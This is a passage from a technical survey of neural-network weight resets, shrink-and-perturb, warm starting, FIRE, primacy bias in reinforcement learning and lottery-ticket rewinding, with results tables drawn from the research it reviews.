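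ReDo used a threshold of 0.65, chosen by a search for the best final performance, and applied it every 100 steps. At that threshold, even unit C, with a score of 0.53, would repeatedly lose its weights. The policy network had only 32 units per layer, so each full reset of a unit replaced 3% of a layer. The experiment is therefore good evidence against frequently resetting active units in a small network, but much weaker evidence about occasionally resetting dead units.

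It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from making the resets partial. ReGraMa is the closest comparison because it also uses gradients, but besides using full resets, it has a different threshold and no running average. McCutcheon and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish exactly how partial resets prevent collapse. Selectivity seems to matter, because performance fell when they made the reset fraction nearly the same for all units.

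The method also did best on two other series of tasks, though with only five runs each. On a sequence of three simplified Atari games, its final score was 52.3, compared with 15.0 for ReGraMa and 1.9 for Adam. On a series of robot-arm tasks, its lead over Adam was much smaller (0.200 to 0.167).

### Gradual change and normalization

Most of these benchmarks switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the abrupt switch itself causes some of the loss of plasticity. When a new task gave images new random labels, they gradually changed the old labels to a uniform distribution over all classes, then to the new labels. When a new task shuffled the pixels, they averaged the old and new versions of each image, with increasing weight on the new one. A more general method draws a growing share of the training examples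 from the new task.

Plasticity loss was much milder when tasks changed gradually. This held on four benchmarks, two with images and two with artificial text, both in fitting the training data and in generalizing. Liu and Mou conclude that existing benchmarks may exaggerate the problem, and they suggest inserting intermediate tasks when a real change is abrupt.

Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the nearest good solution only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. They prove this for a simplified case in which the new loss is $g(\theta)=f(W\theta)$, where $f$ is the old loss and $W$ is a matrix close to the identity. The proof also requires the loss to be smooth and bowl-shaped around the solution. This case is easier than usual because the transformation moves the minimum without raising it, so a solution as good as the old one is always nearby, which may not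 be true for a real new task.

Gradual change doesn't always prevent plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues also tested a problem in which one input bit flips occasionally and the rule for the correct answer stays fixed. The error increased over time with all six activation functions they tried, and with ReLU and tanh it rose to the level of a linear model. However, the network had only five hidden units, and each flip is a small but sudden change.

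Normalization, another possible remedy, rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, which should keep units from becoming permanently inactive (dead). Dohare and colleagues tested online normalization, a variant that works with one example at a time, on the shuffled digits. Used alone, it improved accuracy on the early tasks but lowered it on later ones, where it also left more dead units than ordinary training. The CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity despite having both batch normalization and weight decay.

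Other combinations work better. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that combining layer normalization with weight decay was highly effective on artificial tasks and Atari games. Vitchutripop and colleagues report that layer normalization and continual backpropagation can each help a pretrained four-legged robot adapt to a jammed leg, a slippery floor or a shifted goal. They tested one abrupt change after pretraining, which measures fast adaptation more than plasticity over hundreds of tasks.

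### Many tasks or one

These experiments show that resets help a network keep learning, but they give little evidence that resets lead to a better final solution on a single fixed task. In the ImageNet test, reinitializing the whole network before every task would give almost the same accuracy as continual backpropagation, but training would be slower. On the 5,000th task, a new network needed about 125 epochs to reach its best accuracy, while the network trained with continual backpropagation needed 10 because it could reuse what it had already learned.

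Resetting mostly stops helping when a network trains on a single task. McCutcheon and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm separately on ten tasks for 2 million steps each. All the methods performed similarly, though ReDo was occasionally slightly worse. The main exception is the walking robot with constant friction, but its training data still changed as its behavior changed.

Transfer learning lies in between, since the task changes only once. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and reset the smallest 5%, 10% or 25% of their weights before training them on new images. They tried four kinds of replacement values, for twelve variants in all. The table shows the best variant for each dataset on SimpleNet, a network with half a million weights.

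| New images | Change in accuracy | Change in training time | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | +2.4 points | Little change | Accuracy only |
| Brain scans | −0.8 points | Over a third fewer epochs | No |
| Fruit | +0.5 points | 18 fewer epochs | No |

Coetzer and colleagues report that larger networks benefited too. But the one significant result for SimpleNet (p = 0.038) compares the best of twelve variants with a single baseline, and at least one of the twelve could easily do this well by chance.

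The texture result also doesn't clearly depend on fresh random values. The best variant replaced the smallest weights with the average pretrained weight, which is usually close to zero. The smallest weights were already close to zero, so the reset barely changed the network.

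## Resetting whole layers or shrinking all weights

Resetting individual units or weights requires a score to choose them, and different scores often lead to different choices. Resetting whole layers or shrinking every weight toward zero is simpler because neither needs such a score. Both methods can help when a network's early training makes it learn less well from later data.

### Warm starting

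A model often needs retraining as new data arrive. A warm start continues from the old weights to save compute. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training a network on half of a dataset until it converged, then on the whole dataset. They compared it with a network trained on the whole dataset from random weights.

A ResNet-18 trained with Adam on half of CIFAR-10 reached 70.5% accuracy. Continuing from those weights on the full dataset (a warm start) raised accuracy to 74.4%, while training from scratch on the full dataset reached 78.0%. The warm start therefore gave about half of the improvement available from doubling the data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 35.0% from a warm start and 41.4% from scratch.

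The damage appeared even when the first stage lasted only a few epochs. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, showed no significant damage. Its loss has only one minimum, so the starting point matters little.

Warm-started networks still fit their training data perfectly but generalize worse to new images. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) distinguishes these two aspects of plasticity as trainability and generalizability.

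Ash and Adams also varied the batch size and learning rate in both stages. Some combinations closed the gap, but training then took about as long as a fresh start. The final weights had little correlation with the warm-started ones, so the second stage had apparently erased most of the effect of the first.

### Shrink-and-perturb

Their remedy changes every weight before training resumes:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\lambda\,\theta_i+p_i,\qquad p_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\quad 0<\lambda<1$$

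In practice, the noise comes from a newly initialized network with its weights scaled down. Unit A from the four-unit network has incoming weights of (0.8, 0.2). If the fresh weights are (−0.3, 0.5), then with $\lambda=0.6$ and a noise scale of 0.01, unit A's weights become (0.477, 0.125).

Shrinking all weights makes a classifier less confident but mostly preserves its decisions. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases or normalization, multiplying every weight by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplies every output score by $\lambda^L$, so the class with the highest score stays the same.

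Shrinking the weights helps balance the gradients from old and new data. Suppose a three-layer network gives an old image a score of 4 for the correct class and 0 for the only other class, so the correct class has a probability of 98%. On a new image, the correct class scores 0 and the wrong one scores 2, so the correct class has a probability of 12%. The gradient with respect to the correct score is proportional to one minus the correct class's probability, so the new image's gradient is 49 times as large as the old image's. Shrinking with $\lambda=0.6$ multiplies the scores by $0.6^3=0.216$. The probabilities become 70% and 39%, and the new image's gradient is only twice as large.

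Ash and Adams measured a large gradient imbalance in warm-started networks and found that shrink-and-perturb reduced it. When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, shrink-and-perturb with $\lambda=0.6$ matched the accuracy of training from scratch and was much faster. Some smaller values of $\lambda$ gave higher accuracy than training from scratch and still saved time.

Changing only the last layer did no better than an ordinary warm start. Adding noise to the weights without shrinking them made training slow. In one test, a fresh start reached 55.2% accuracy in 34 minutes and a warm start reached 50.8% in 14 minutes. The largest amount of noise raised the warm start's accuracy to 54.4%, but training took 165 minutes.

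*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) treats warm starts differently, by raising the effective learning rate (the size of each update relative to the weights) again. Shrinking the weights has a similar effect. If they are 0.6 times as large, an update of the same size is 1.67 times as large relative to them.

### DASH and FIRE

Shrink-and-perturb shrinks useful and harmful weights by the same factor. *DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) introduces direction-aware shrinking, which uses the data to set how much each unit's weights shrink. Weights shrink less if they point in a direction that reduces the loss. The method is meant to keep useful features while weakening memorized noise.

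Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, treat the reset as an optimization problem. For each weight matrix $W$, they look for the closest matrix that should also be easy to train:

$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \lVert W-\widetilde W\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde W^\top\widetilde W=I$$

The first part keeps the new weights near the old ones. The constraint requires each unit's incoming weight vector to have length one and be orthogonal to those of the other units. The exact solution is $W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$.

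For example, suppose a matrix scales its input by 2 in one direction and by 0.5 in another. These factors are its singular values. The exact solution keeps the directions but changes both factors to 1. Multiplying the matrix by 0.6 would change the factors to 1.2 and 0.3, so the first would still be four times the second.

To avoid the cost of an exact solution, FIRE divides the matrix by its overall size and repeats a simple update, called the Newton–Schulz iteration:

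$$X_0=\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert_F},\qquad X_{k+1}=1.5\,X_k-0.5\,X_kX_k^\top X_k$$

In the example, the factors start at 0.97 and 0.24, and five steps bring them to 1.00 and 0.98. In a wide layer, five steps leave the factors further from 1. If a 512 × 512 matrix had equal singular values, the division would reduce each to 0.044, and five steps would raise them only to 0.33. The practical method can therefore also shrink the weights considerably. Han and colleagues nonetheless found that five steps worked well, and the procedure added less than 1% to training time.

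They prove that meeting the constraint limits the curvature of the loss and keeps the effective rank high. They also prove that it makes all units in a layer equally active on average, so none would be dormant by ReDo's measure. But this last proof assumes normally distributed inputs centered on zero. Unit D receives only non-negative inputs, so it would stay dead as long as its weights were negative, whatever their length.

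In the main vision test, networks trained on 10% of the data and then on all of it, which is a severe test because small first subsets cause the most damage. FIRE did best on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but DASH did better on CIFAR-100 with a small vision transformer. When the data arrived in ten stages, full resets and DASH caused a sharp drop in accuracy at each stage, but FIRE caused little or none.

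Continual backpropagation and ReDo did poorly in these tests. They mainly preserve trainability, which warm-started networks haven't lost.

### Warm starts under standard training

The warm-start gap may largely result from light regularization. Zaidi and colleagues split a dataset into five parts that arrived one after another. Without regularization, warm starts were clearly worse than fresh starts, and shrink-and-perturb was better than both. With data augmentation (random changes to the training images), weight decay and a learning-rate schedule, all three methods gave about the same accuracy.

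*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* likewise finds no harm from warm starts under standard training schemes. This held for training from scratch, fine-tuning pretrained models and training foundation models.

Ash and Adams tested regularization mostly one kind at a time. With their strongest weight penalty, a fresh start reached 72.7% accuracy and a warm start 63.9%. They used no data augmentation and generally kept the learning rate constant, so the combination of methods may be what closes the gap.

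### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

Bad early training does more damage in reinforcement learning, because an agent that has learned badly also collects worse data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning.

In an extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience and trained on them for 100,000 updates. It then trained normally for almost a million more steps without recovering. A weight penalty did not prevent this at any of the 11 strengths tested.

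A second experiment showed that the problem was in the network, not the data. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer (its store of past experience) to a new agent with random weights, which quickly learned to run.

One remedy is to reset the agent's last layers periodically and keep the replay buffer. The agent loses its current behavior but can relearn it from the stored data. In experiments that also emptied the buffer, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

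The table shows interquartile mean scores for three standard agents. Each score uses the best settings found with or without resets.

| Agent | Tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| DrQ | Controlling simulated robots from images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |
| SAC | Controlling simulated robots from their physical state | All | 501 | 656 |

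The Atari agent improved on 18 games and got worse on 8. Its ordinary mean rose much more, from 0.58 to 0.90, but over half of that increase came from one game, *Up N Down*.

How many layers to reset seems to depend on how hard it is to learn good features. On Atari, resetting the last layer worked best, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the early layers of an Atari agent contain much of its knowledge. The SAC agent receives the robot's physical state directly and typically has only three layers, so relearning everything is easier.

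Resets worked almost as well when the layers returned to the exact random values they had at the start of training. The benefit therefore comes from removing what the old weights had learned, not from drawing new random values that might happen to be better, which is what helps in the ten-component example. Resetting the optimizer state made almost no difference.

Resets matter more when an agent reuses its data heavily. The next table gives SAC scores for different numbers of updates per step.

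| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per step, resets appear to lower the score, though the confidence intervals overlap. But the best score with resets is well above the best score without them, so resets do more than repair the damage from too many updates.

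Each reset causes a temporary drop in performance. The agent can recover in only a few thousand steps because the replay buffer already contains plenty of data. On a task where the agent consistently succeeded without resets, resetting caused these drops and brought little benefit. Even a short drop could be unacceptable for a robot in use. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training on stored data for a while before the agent acts again, or temporarily mixing the old and new agents' behavior.

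Han and colleagues compared FIRE with full resets at the midpoint of training. FIRE did better in one of three Atari games and about as well in the other two.

### Repeated resets on a fixed dataset

Image classifiers with a fixed dataset have no new data to adapt to, but resets could still help them by removing memorized details. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed a layerwise method around the common finding that early layers learn general patterns while later layers specialize. It divides the network into blocks and works upward:

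1. Train the whole network.
2. Scale the first block's weights back to their initial size, and normalize the block's output.
3. Reset everything above the first block, then retrain the whole network.
4. Repeat the process keeping the first two blocks, then the first three, and so on.

An artificial problem illustrates the benefit of layerwise resets. Each input has 128 numbers. The first three identify one of eight classes, and the other 125 are noise. After 1,800 steps on 256 examples, an ordinary network classified all the training examples correctly but only 50.7% of the test examples. With layerwise resets and the same number of steps, test accuracy was 72.3%.

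Resetting random weights gave 72.9%, so favoring the early layers offered no clear advantage here. Resetting the smallest weights gave only 53.4%.

The layerwise method often did best across 12 image datasets and four kinds of network. However, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, which made some baselines weak. On one set of bird photographs, a VGG16 network reached 5.5% accuracy without resets and 9.8% with layerwise resets. Resetting only the fully connected layers at the end of the network gave 13.2%. Some of the layerwise method's gain also comes from its rescaling and normalization steps.

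Zaidi and colleagues tested resets against better baselines, training more than 15,000 networks. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method on the two CIFAR datasets, and gave every method the same number of updates. The table shows ResNet-18's test accuracy as they added more regularization.

| Regularization | CIFAR-10, no resets | CIFAR-10, layerwise | CIFAR-10, shrink-and-perturb | CIFAR-100, no resets | CIFAR-100, layerwise | CIFAR-100, shrink-and-perturb |
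|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 63.1% |
| Data augmentation | 92.5% | 92.6% | 93.1% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Augmentation and learning-rate schedule | 92.8% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| Augmentation, schedule and weight decay | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Shrink-and-perturb improved accuracy by 7.6 points on CIFAR-100 without regularization, but slightly reduced it with full regularization. Similarly, in a preliminary test on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 59.1% to 63.7% without augmentation but lowered it from 70.8% to 69.7% with augmentation.

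Without regularization, dividing training into 2 to 25 stages, with a reset between stages, improved accuracy, and 5 to 20 stages usually worked best. With full regularization, accuracy fell steadily as the number of stages increased.

Shrinking the weights had less to add alongside weight decay, perhaps partly because shrink-and-perturb and weight decay both keep the weights small. Without either, the weights keep growing throughout training. With weight decay, all the methods ended with weights of similar size.

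Resets can still be useful when there is no time for careful tuning. On CIFAR-100, shrink-and-perturb kept accuracy above 73% across a range of learning rates and weight-decay settings, while ordinary training fell to 67.6% at one setting.

Resets did improve one result under full regularization: combining shrink-and-perturb with self-distillation raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 59.1% to 61.0%. Self-distillation also trains the network to match its own predictions from before the reset. Shrink-and-perturb alone made no difference there, so the gain depended on distillation.

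### Wrong labels

Resets help more reliably when some training labels are wrong. When Zaidi and colleagues gave random labels to 20% or 40% of the training images and kept full regularization, both reset methods improved accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet with 40% random labels, shrink-and-perturb with self-distillation raised accuracy by more than 15 points.

The likely reason is that networks learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels. Periodic resets may interrupt this memorization before it becomes strong. Training for fewer epochs did not close the gap. The layerwise method did better than shrink-and-perturb here, perhaps because it resets the later layers most often and those layers memorize more.

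Bae, Song and Jeong (2024), in *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise*, also studied wrong labels. After each update, they rewind the network, with a small probability $r$, to the weights that had the lowest validation loss so far. Training then continues with different random batches and may find better weights.

They motivate this with a result from physics about a particle that moves randomly while drifting toward a target. If the target is a distance $L$ away, the drift speed is $v$ and the diffusion coefficient (the strength of the random motion) is $D$, occasional returns to the start reduce the average search time when

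$$\frac{Lv}{2D}<1$$

With all three equal to 1, the average time without returns is 1. Returning once per unit of time on average reduces it to 0.86, because returns cut short the paths that wander far from the target. By analogy, rewinding should help more when training is noisier and the pull toward the right solution is weaker. In the experiments, smaller batches and more wrong labels did increase the benefit of rewinding.

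Bae and colleagues then rewound only part of a small convolutional network trained with 40% wrong labels. Rewinding the later, fully connected layers worked better than rewinding the whole network, but rewinding the early, convolutional layers did not help. Freezing the later layers at their best point while the early layers continued to train also helped considerably. These results fit the idea that most memorization happens in the later layers.

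The advantage of partial rewinding did not carry over to a larger network, ResNet-34. The table shows the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with rewinding.

| Wrong labels | No rewinding | Later layers only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 80.8% | 83.7% | 86.3% |
| 60% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 79.5% |

Bae and colleagues conclude that the best part to rewind depends on the network and the loss function. Adding rewinding to two specialized methods for handling wrong labels, each at its best known settings, gave no significant improvement, so the benefits overlap, as with ordinary regularization.

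### Language models

Researchers have tested these methods far less on language models. Han and colleagues trained a GPT model with about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then on a mixture of those articles and other web text. FIRE gave a lower validation loss than continuing training without a reset, and did better than carefully tuned shrink-and-perturb. A full reset was worse than continuing, even when long training on the first dataset had already caused some loss of plasticity, because the restored plasticity did not make up for losing everything the model had learned about language.

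In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) studied resets at the input and output of a language model. They first trained a model briefly on one kind of data. Before the main training, they replaced the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and reset the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the output layer, so only the layers in between carried over.

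These layers still gave the model a large early advantage when the first stage used ordinary text, but a much smaller one when it used Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matching brackets. Most of the early advantage came from an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

After 30 million words of the main training, a randomly initialized model that started with only this circuit had about 80% of the full advantage. Resetting only the circuit in the pretrained model removed almost all of the advantage. A hand-built circuit with no information about any particular language restored the full advantage.

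The advantage faded as models without a head start formed their own induction circuits. By 300 million words, the best of the models first trained on brackets was the better starting point. A short experiment can therefore be misleading about which parts are worth keeping, because some parts only save the time needed to relearn them.

Neither experiment tests whether repeated resets improve a language model trained on a single fixed body of text. That would require comparing partial resets with an uninterrupted run of the same length, with both carefully tuned. It would also require larger models, as Han and colleagues acknowledge for FIRE. Large language models usually train on most of their text no more than a few times, so they may have less memorized detail for a reset to remove.

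## Rewinding pruned networks to early weights

Rewinding preserves information from earlier in training, which a reset discards. Research on pruning, which removes weights from a network, shows that the remaining sparse network may train well from its original starting weights but badly from fresh ones.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning can often remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing accuracy. Training an equally sparse network from the start usually works worse. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) suggest that this is because the sparse network has the wrong starting weights. They hypothesize that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They call this subnetwork a winning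 ticket.

They find tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network from its starting weights $\theta_0$.
2. Remove the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values, setting them to zero for good.
3. Return the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$.
4. Repeat until the network is small enough.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so ten rounds keep $0.8^{10}$, or about 10.7%, of the original weights. This takes ten full training runs, plus one more to train the ticket. Removing 89.3% of the weights after a single run takes much less compute, but iterative pruning produces smaller tickets.

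Suppose training produced the four-unit network's weights. It has 12 weights, so the first round removes two: unit A's 0.2 and unit C's −0.3. This lowers the output on the example input from 0.35 to 0.30. The dead unit D keeps all its weights. The ten remaining weights then return to their starting values.

Frankle and Carbin first tested the method on LeNet, a small network with 266,000 weights, using the MNIST digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets with as few as 3.6% of the weights were at least as accurate as the full network.

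The control networks used the same masks but fresh random weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, the original ticket learned 2.51 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The control was less accurate than the full network at this size, while the tickets did not become less accurate than the full network until 2.9% of the weights remained. The mask alone therefore can't explain why tickets train well.

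The surviving weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started close to their final values.

The starting weights matter less when pruning is mild. With up to 80% of its weights removed, the larger VGG-19 can match the full network even from new random weights. The starting weights also don't matter for masks chosen before training. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which redrawing the weights under such masks left accuracy unchanged. A mask chosen after training seems to be tied to the starting weights because training from them determines which weights end up large.

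Frankle and Carbin also conjecture, but did not test, that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork. If so, large networks would be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks, and resampling dead features in a sparse autoencoder would supply new candidates.

### Rewinding to a later step

The original method failed on deeper networks at their usual learning rates. The table shows test accuracy from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). "Low" means a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

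| Network | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Same mask, fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20, low | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16, low | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

At the usual learning rate, pruned networks did no better with their original starting weights than with fresh ones. A lower rate restored the advantage of the original weights but made the full network less accurate. Gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training had a similar effect.

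Frankle and colleagues found it better to return the surviving weights to their values after $k$ steps of training. For ResNet-20, rewinding to step 500 of 63,000 let a network with 16.8% of the weights match the full one.

They explain the need for these early steps with a test of linear mode connectivity:

1. Train a network for $k$ steps and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and different random changes to the images.
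3. Measure the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$.

If $E$ is the error, the height of the barrier between the copies is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\frac{E(W_1)+E(W_2)}{2}$$

Frankle and colleagues check 30 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. They call the network at step $k$ stable if the barrier is below 2 percentage points.

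A barrier can exist between two perfect solutions. For example, two ReLU units with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 compute the absolute value of a number. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between the two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is always zero.

Copies made at the start of training ended up with large error barriers between them in every network except LeNet. At the usual learning rates, the error along the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. All the networks became stable later in training, and the pruned ones did so at least as early as the full ones.

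| Network | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Step 2,000 (3% of training) | Step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | Step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | Epoch 18 (20%) | Epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | Epoch 28 (16%) | Epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Pruned networks began to match the full network's accuracy at about the same rewinding points where they became stable. Networks whose tickets worked from the original starting weights were also stable from the start. This correlation is fairly convincing because lowering the learning rate produced both stability and working tickets. Randomly pruned networks, and pruned networks with fresh weights, were neither stable nor as accurate as the full network at any rewinding point tested, again with LeNet as a partial exception.

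### When the region is settled

Stability means that the data order no longer determines which broad region of solutions the network reaches. The network becomes stable long before its weights settle. ResNet-20 classifies nearly 80% of images correctly at step 2,000 and about 91.5% at the end of training, so its error rate still falls by more than half after that step.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every pair for the full number of steps after the copy was made, which left the barriers practically unchanged.

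Ordinary training noise no longer changes which region the network ends up in, but the larger disturbances that Kwok and colleagues tested still can. The regions are also not completely separate, since earlier research found curved paths of nearly constant error between networks that have a barrier on the straight line between them.

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) investigated what ResNet-20 gains in the steps before a good rewinding point. To test whether training only gives the weights a better overall distribution, they shuffled the step-500 weights within each layer, which keeps the distribution but changes which connection has which value. The pruned network then did no better than from its original starting weights. Adding random noise did less damage, as long as its standard deviation was no more than about half to one times that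 of the initial weights.

The early steps also depend on the data. Pretraining on random labels for up to ten epochs did not help, and longer pretraining made accuracy worse. Pretraining on a task that doesn't use the true labels, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated, could roughly replace the early steps but took about 32 times as long. A good rewinding point therefore contains information about the images, stored in particular weights, that a better random initialization would not supply.

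### Rewinding only the learning rate

Rewinding to step $k$ usually restores the learning rate from that step as well as the weights. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, separated the effects of the two by comparing three ways to retrain a pruned network. For example, their ResNet-50 trains for 90 epochs, with a learning rate that falls in stages from 0.4 to 0.0004. If retraining lasts 60 epochs, the three methods start as follows.

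| Method | Surviving weights | Learning rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | From epoch 90 | 0.0004, then constant |
| Weight rewinding | From epoch 30 | 0.04, then falling as before |
| Learning-rate rewinding | From epoch 90 | 0.04, then falling as before |

Weight rewinding gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on all the image and translation networks tested. Learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding in every case. With 20% pruning per round, learning-rate rewinding reduced ResNet-50 to about a sixth of its weights with no loss of accuracy, a record at the time.

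Both kinds of rewinding outperformed fine-tuning given the same retraining time, when that time was 25% to 90% of the original training time. For weight rewinding, this means returning the weights to their values from between 10% and 75% of the way through training. Rewinding to the start reduced accuracy, except when pruning removed whole convolutional filters (groups of weights that work as a unit) rather than single weights. In that case, the exact starting values seem to matter little.

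So early weights aren't necessary for an accurate pruned network, as long as the final weights are available. The higher learning rate probably provides most of the benefit, as it may in warm-started networks, but Renda and colleagues did not investigate why it helps. Weight rewinding still comes close even though it undoes much of the training, which shows that the mask itself is valuable.

The procedure requires a lot of training. Reducing ResNet-50 to a sixth of its size takes eight rounds after the first run, or 810 epochs in total. A rival method took 376 epochs of retraining to reach about a fifth of the original size, though this figure excludes the computation used to search for how much to prune in each layer.

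### What the mask contributes

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, varied each part of the original procedure on four small networks. Keeping the weights that had grown most in absolute value worked as well as keeping the largest, and sometimes slightly better. The success of tickets therefore doesn't depend on one exact pruning rule.

Zhou and colleagues also tested what to do with the removed weights. Freezing them at zero generally worked much better than freezing them at their starting values, probably because weights that end up small were mostly moving toward zero during training, and pruning moves them further in that direction. They then froze a removed weight at zero only if it had moved toward zero, and otherwise at its starting value. This supported the explanation, doing as well as ordinary pruning when they removed few weights and better when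 they removed many.

If masking moves weights the way training would, a mask alone should improve an untrained network. Zhou and colleagues kept weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, then applied this mask to the original untrained weights. Accuracy was 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing on either dataset. Setting each surviving weight in a layer to plus or minus a single value raised the best results to 86% and 41%. They call masks that improve an untrained network in this way supermasks.

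Later research went further. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an earlier result in which a subnetwork of an untrained Wide-ResNet50 matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Researchers call these subnetworks strong lottery tickets because they need no weight training, only a search for the mask that selects which weights to keep.

### Do the signs matter most?

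Zhou and colleagues also replaced the surviving weights' starting values. They tried fresh random values, the old values in a new order, and a single constant for each layer. All three did worse than the original values when the signs were random, but about as well when each weight kept its original starting sign. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training has difficulty moving a weight through zero, so it helps to start on the correct side.

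Frankle, Schwab and Morcos found that this did not hold for deeper networks. Combining the signs from step 500 of ResNet-20's training with the magnitudes (absolute values) from the start worked no better than using the starting weights. The reverse combination, with magnitudes from step 500 and signs from the start, helped considerably. By step 2,000, signs and magnitudes helped about equally, and using both still worked best.

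In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) instead took signs from later in training. They removed 90% of ResNet-50's weights with three methods that prune during training, then retrained from different combinations of signs and magnitudes. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Starting weights under the learned mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pruning run) | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
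| Final signs, random magnitudes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Epoch-10 signs, random magnitudes | 73.97% | 73.32% | 71.70% |
| Final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

The signs of the final weights were enough to recover full accuracy, while their magnitudes helped little. But about half of these signs differed from the initial ones, as one would expect if the two sets were unrelated. Most of the changes came in the first ten epochs, which fits the evidence that the early phase of training determines which region training ends in.

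Gadhikar and colleagues also tried to help a sparse network find the right signs itself. Their method, Sign-In, represents each weight as the product of two trainable numbers, $m$ and $w$. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so if both shrink to zero, both gradients vanish and the weight gets stuck. Sign-In avoids this by periodically rescaling the two numbers so that $m^2-w^2=1$, without changing their product. After rescaling, $m$ is nonzero even if the product is zero, so $w$ can still move and the weight can change sign.

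This rescaling is a kind of reset that doesn't change the network's function. It improved sparse training from scratch but did not match methods that begin with a full network. Gadhikar and colleagues prove that no such rewriting of the weights can fully replace the sign changes that training the full network first makes possible.

In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) found a possible reason why signs had failed in some deeper networks. They pruned networks with learning-rate rewinding, then transferred the mask and signs to new random magnitudes. This worked only if they also kept the trained parameters of the normalization layers, which scale and shift the values passing through the network. The scales start at 1 and nearly always stay positive, so their signs contain almost no information.

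Their solution is to use a random mixture of the current and initial normalization parameters at each step of the pruning run. The network then learns weights that work with either set. On ImageNet, this improved the results of training from new magnitudes:

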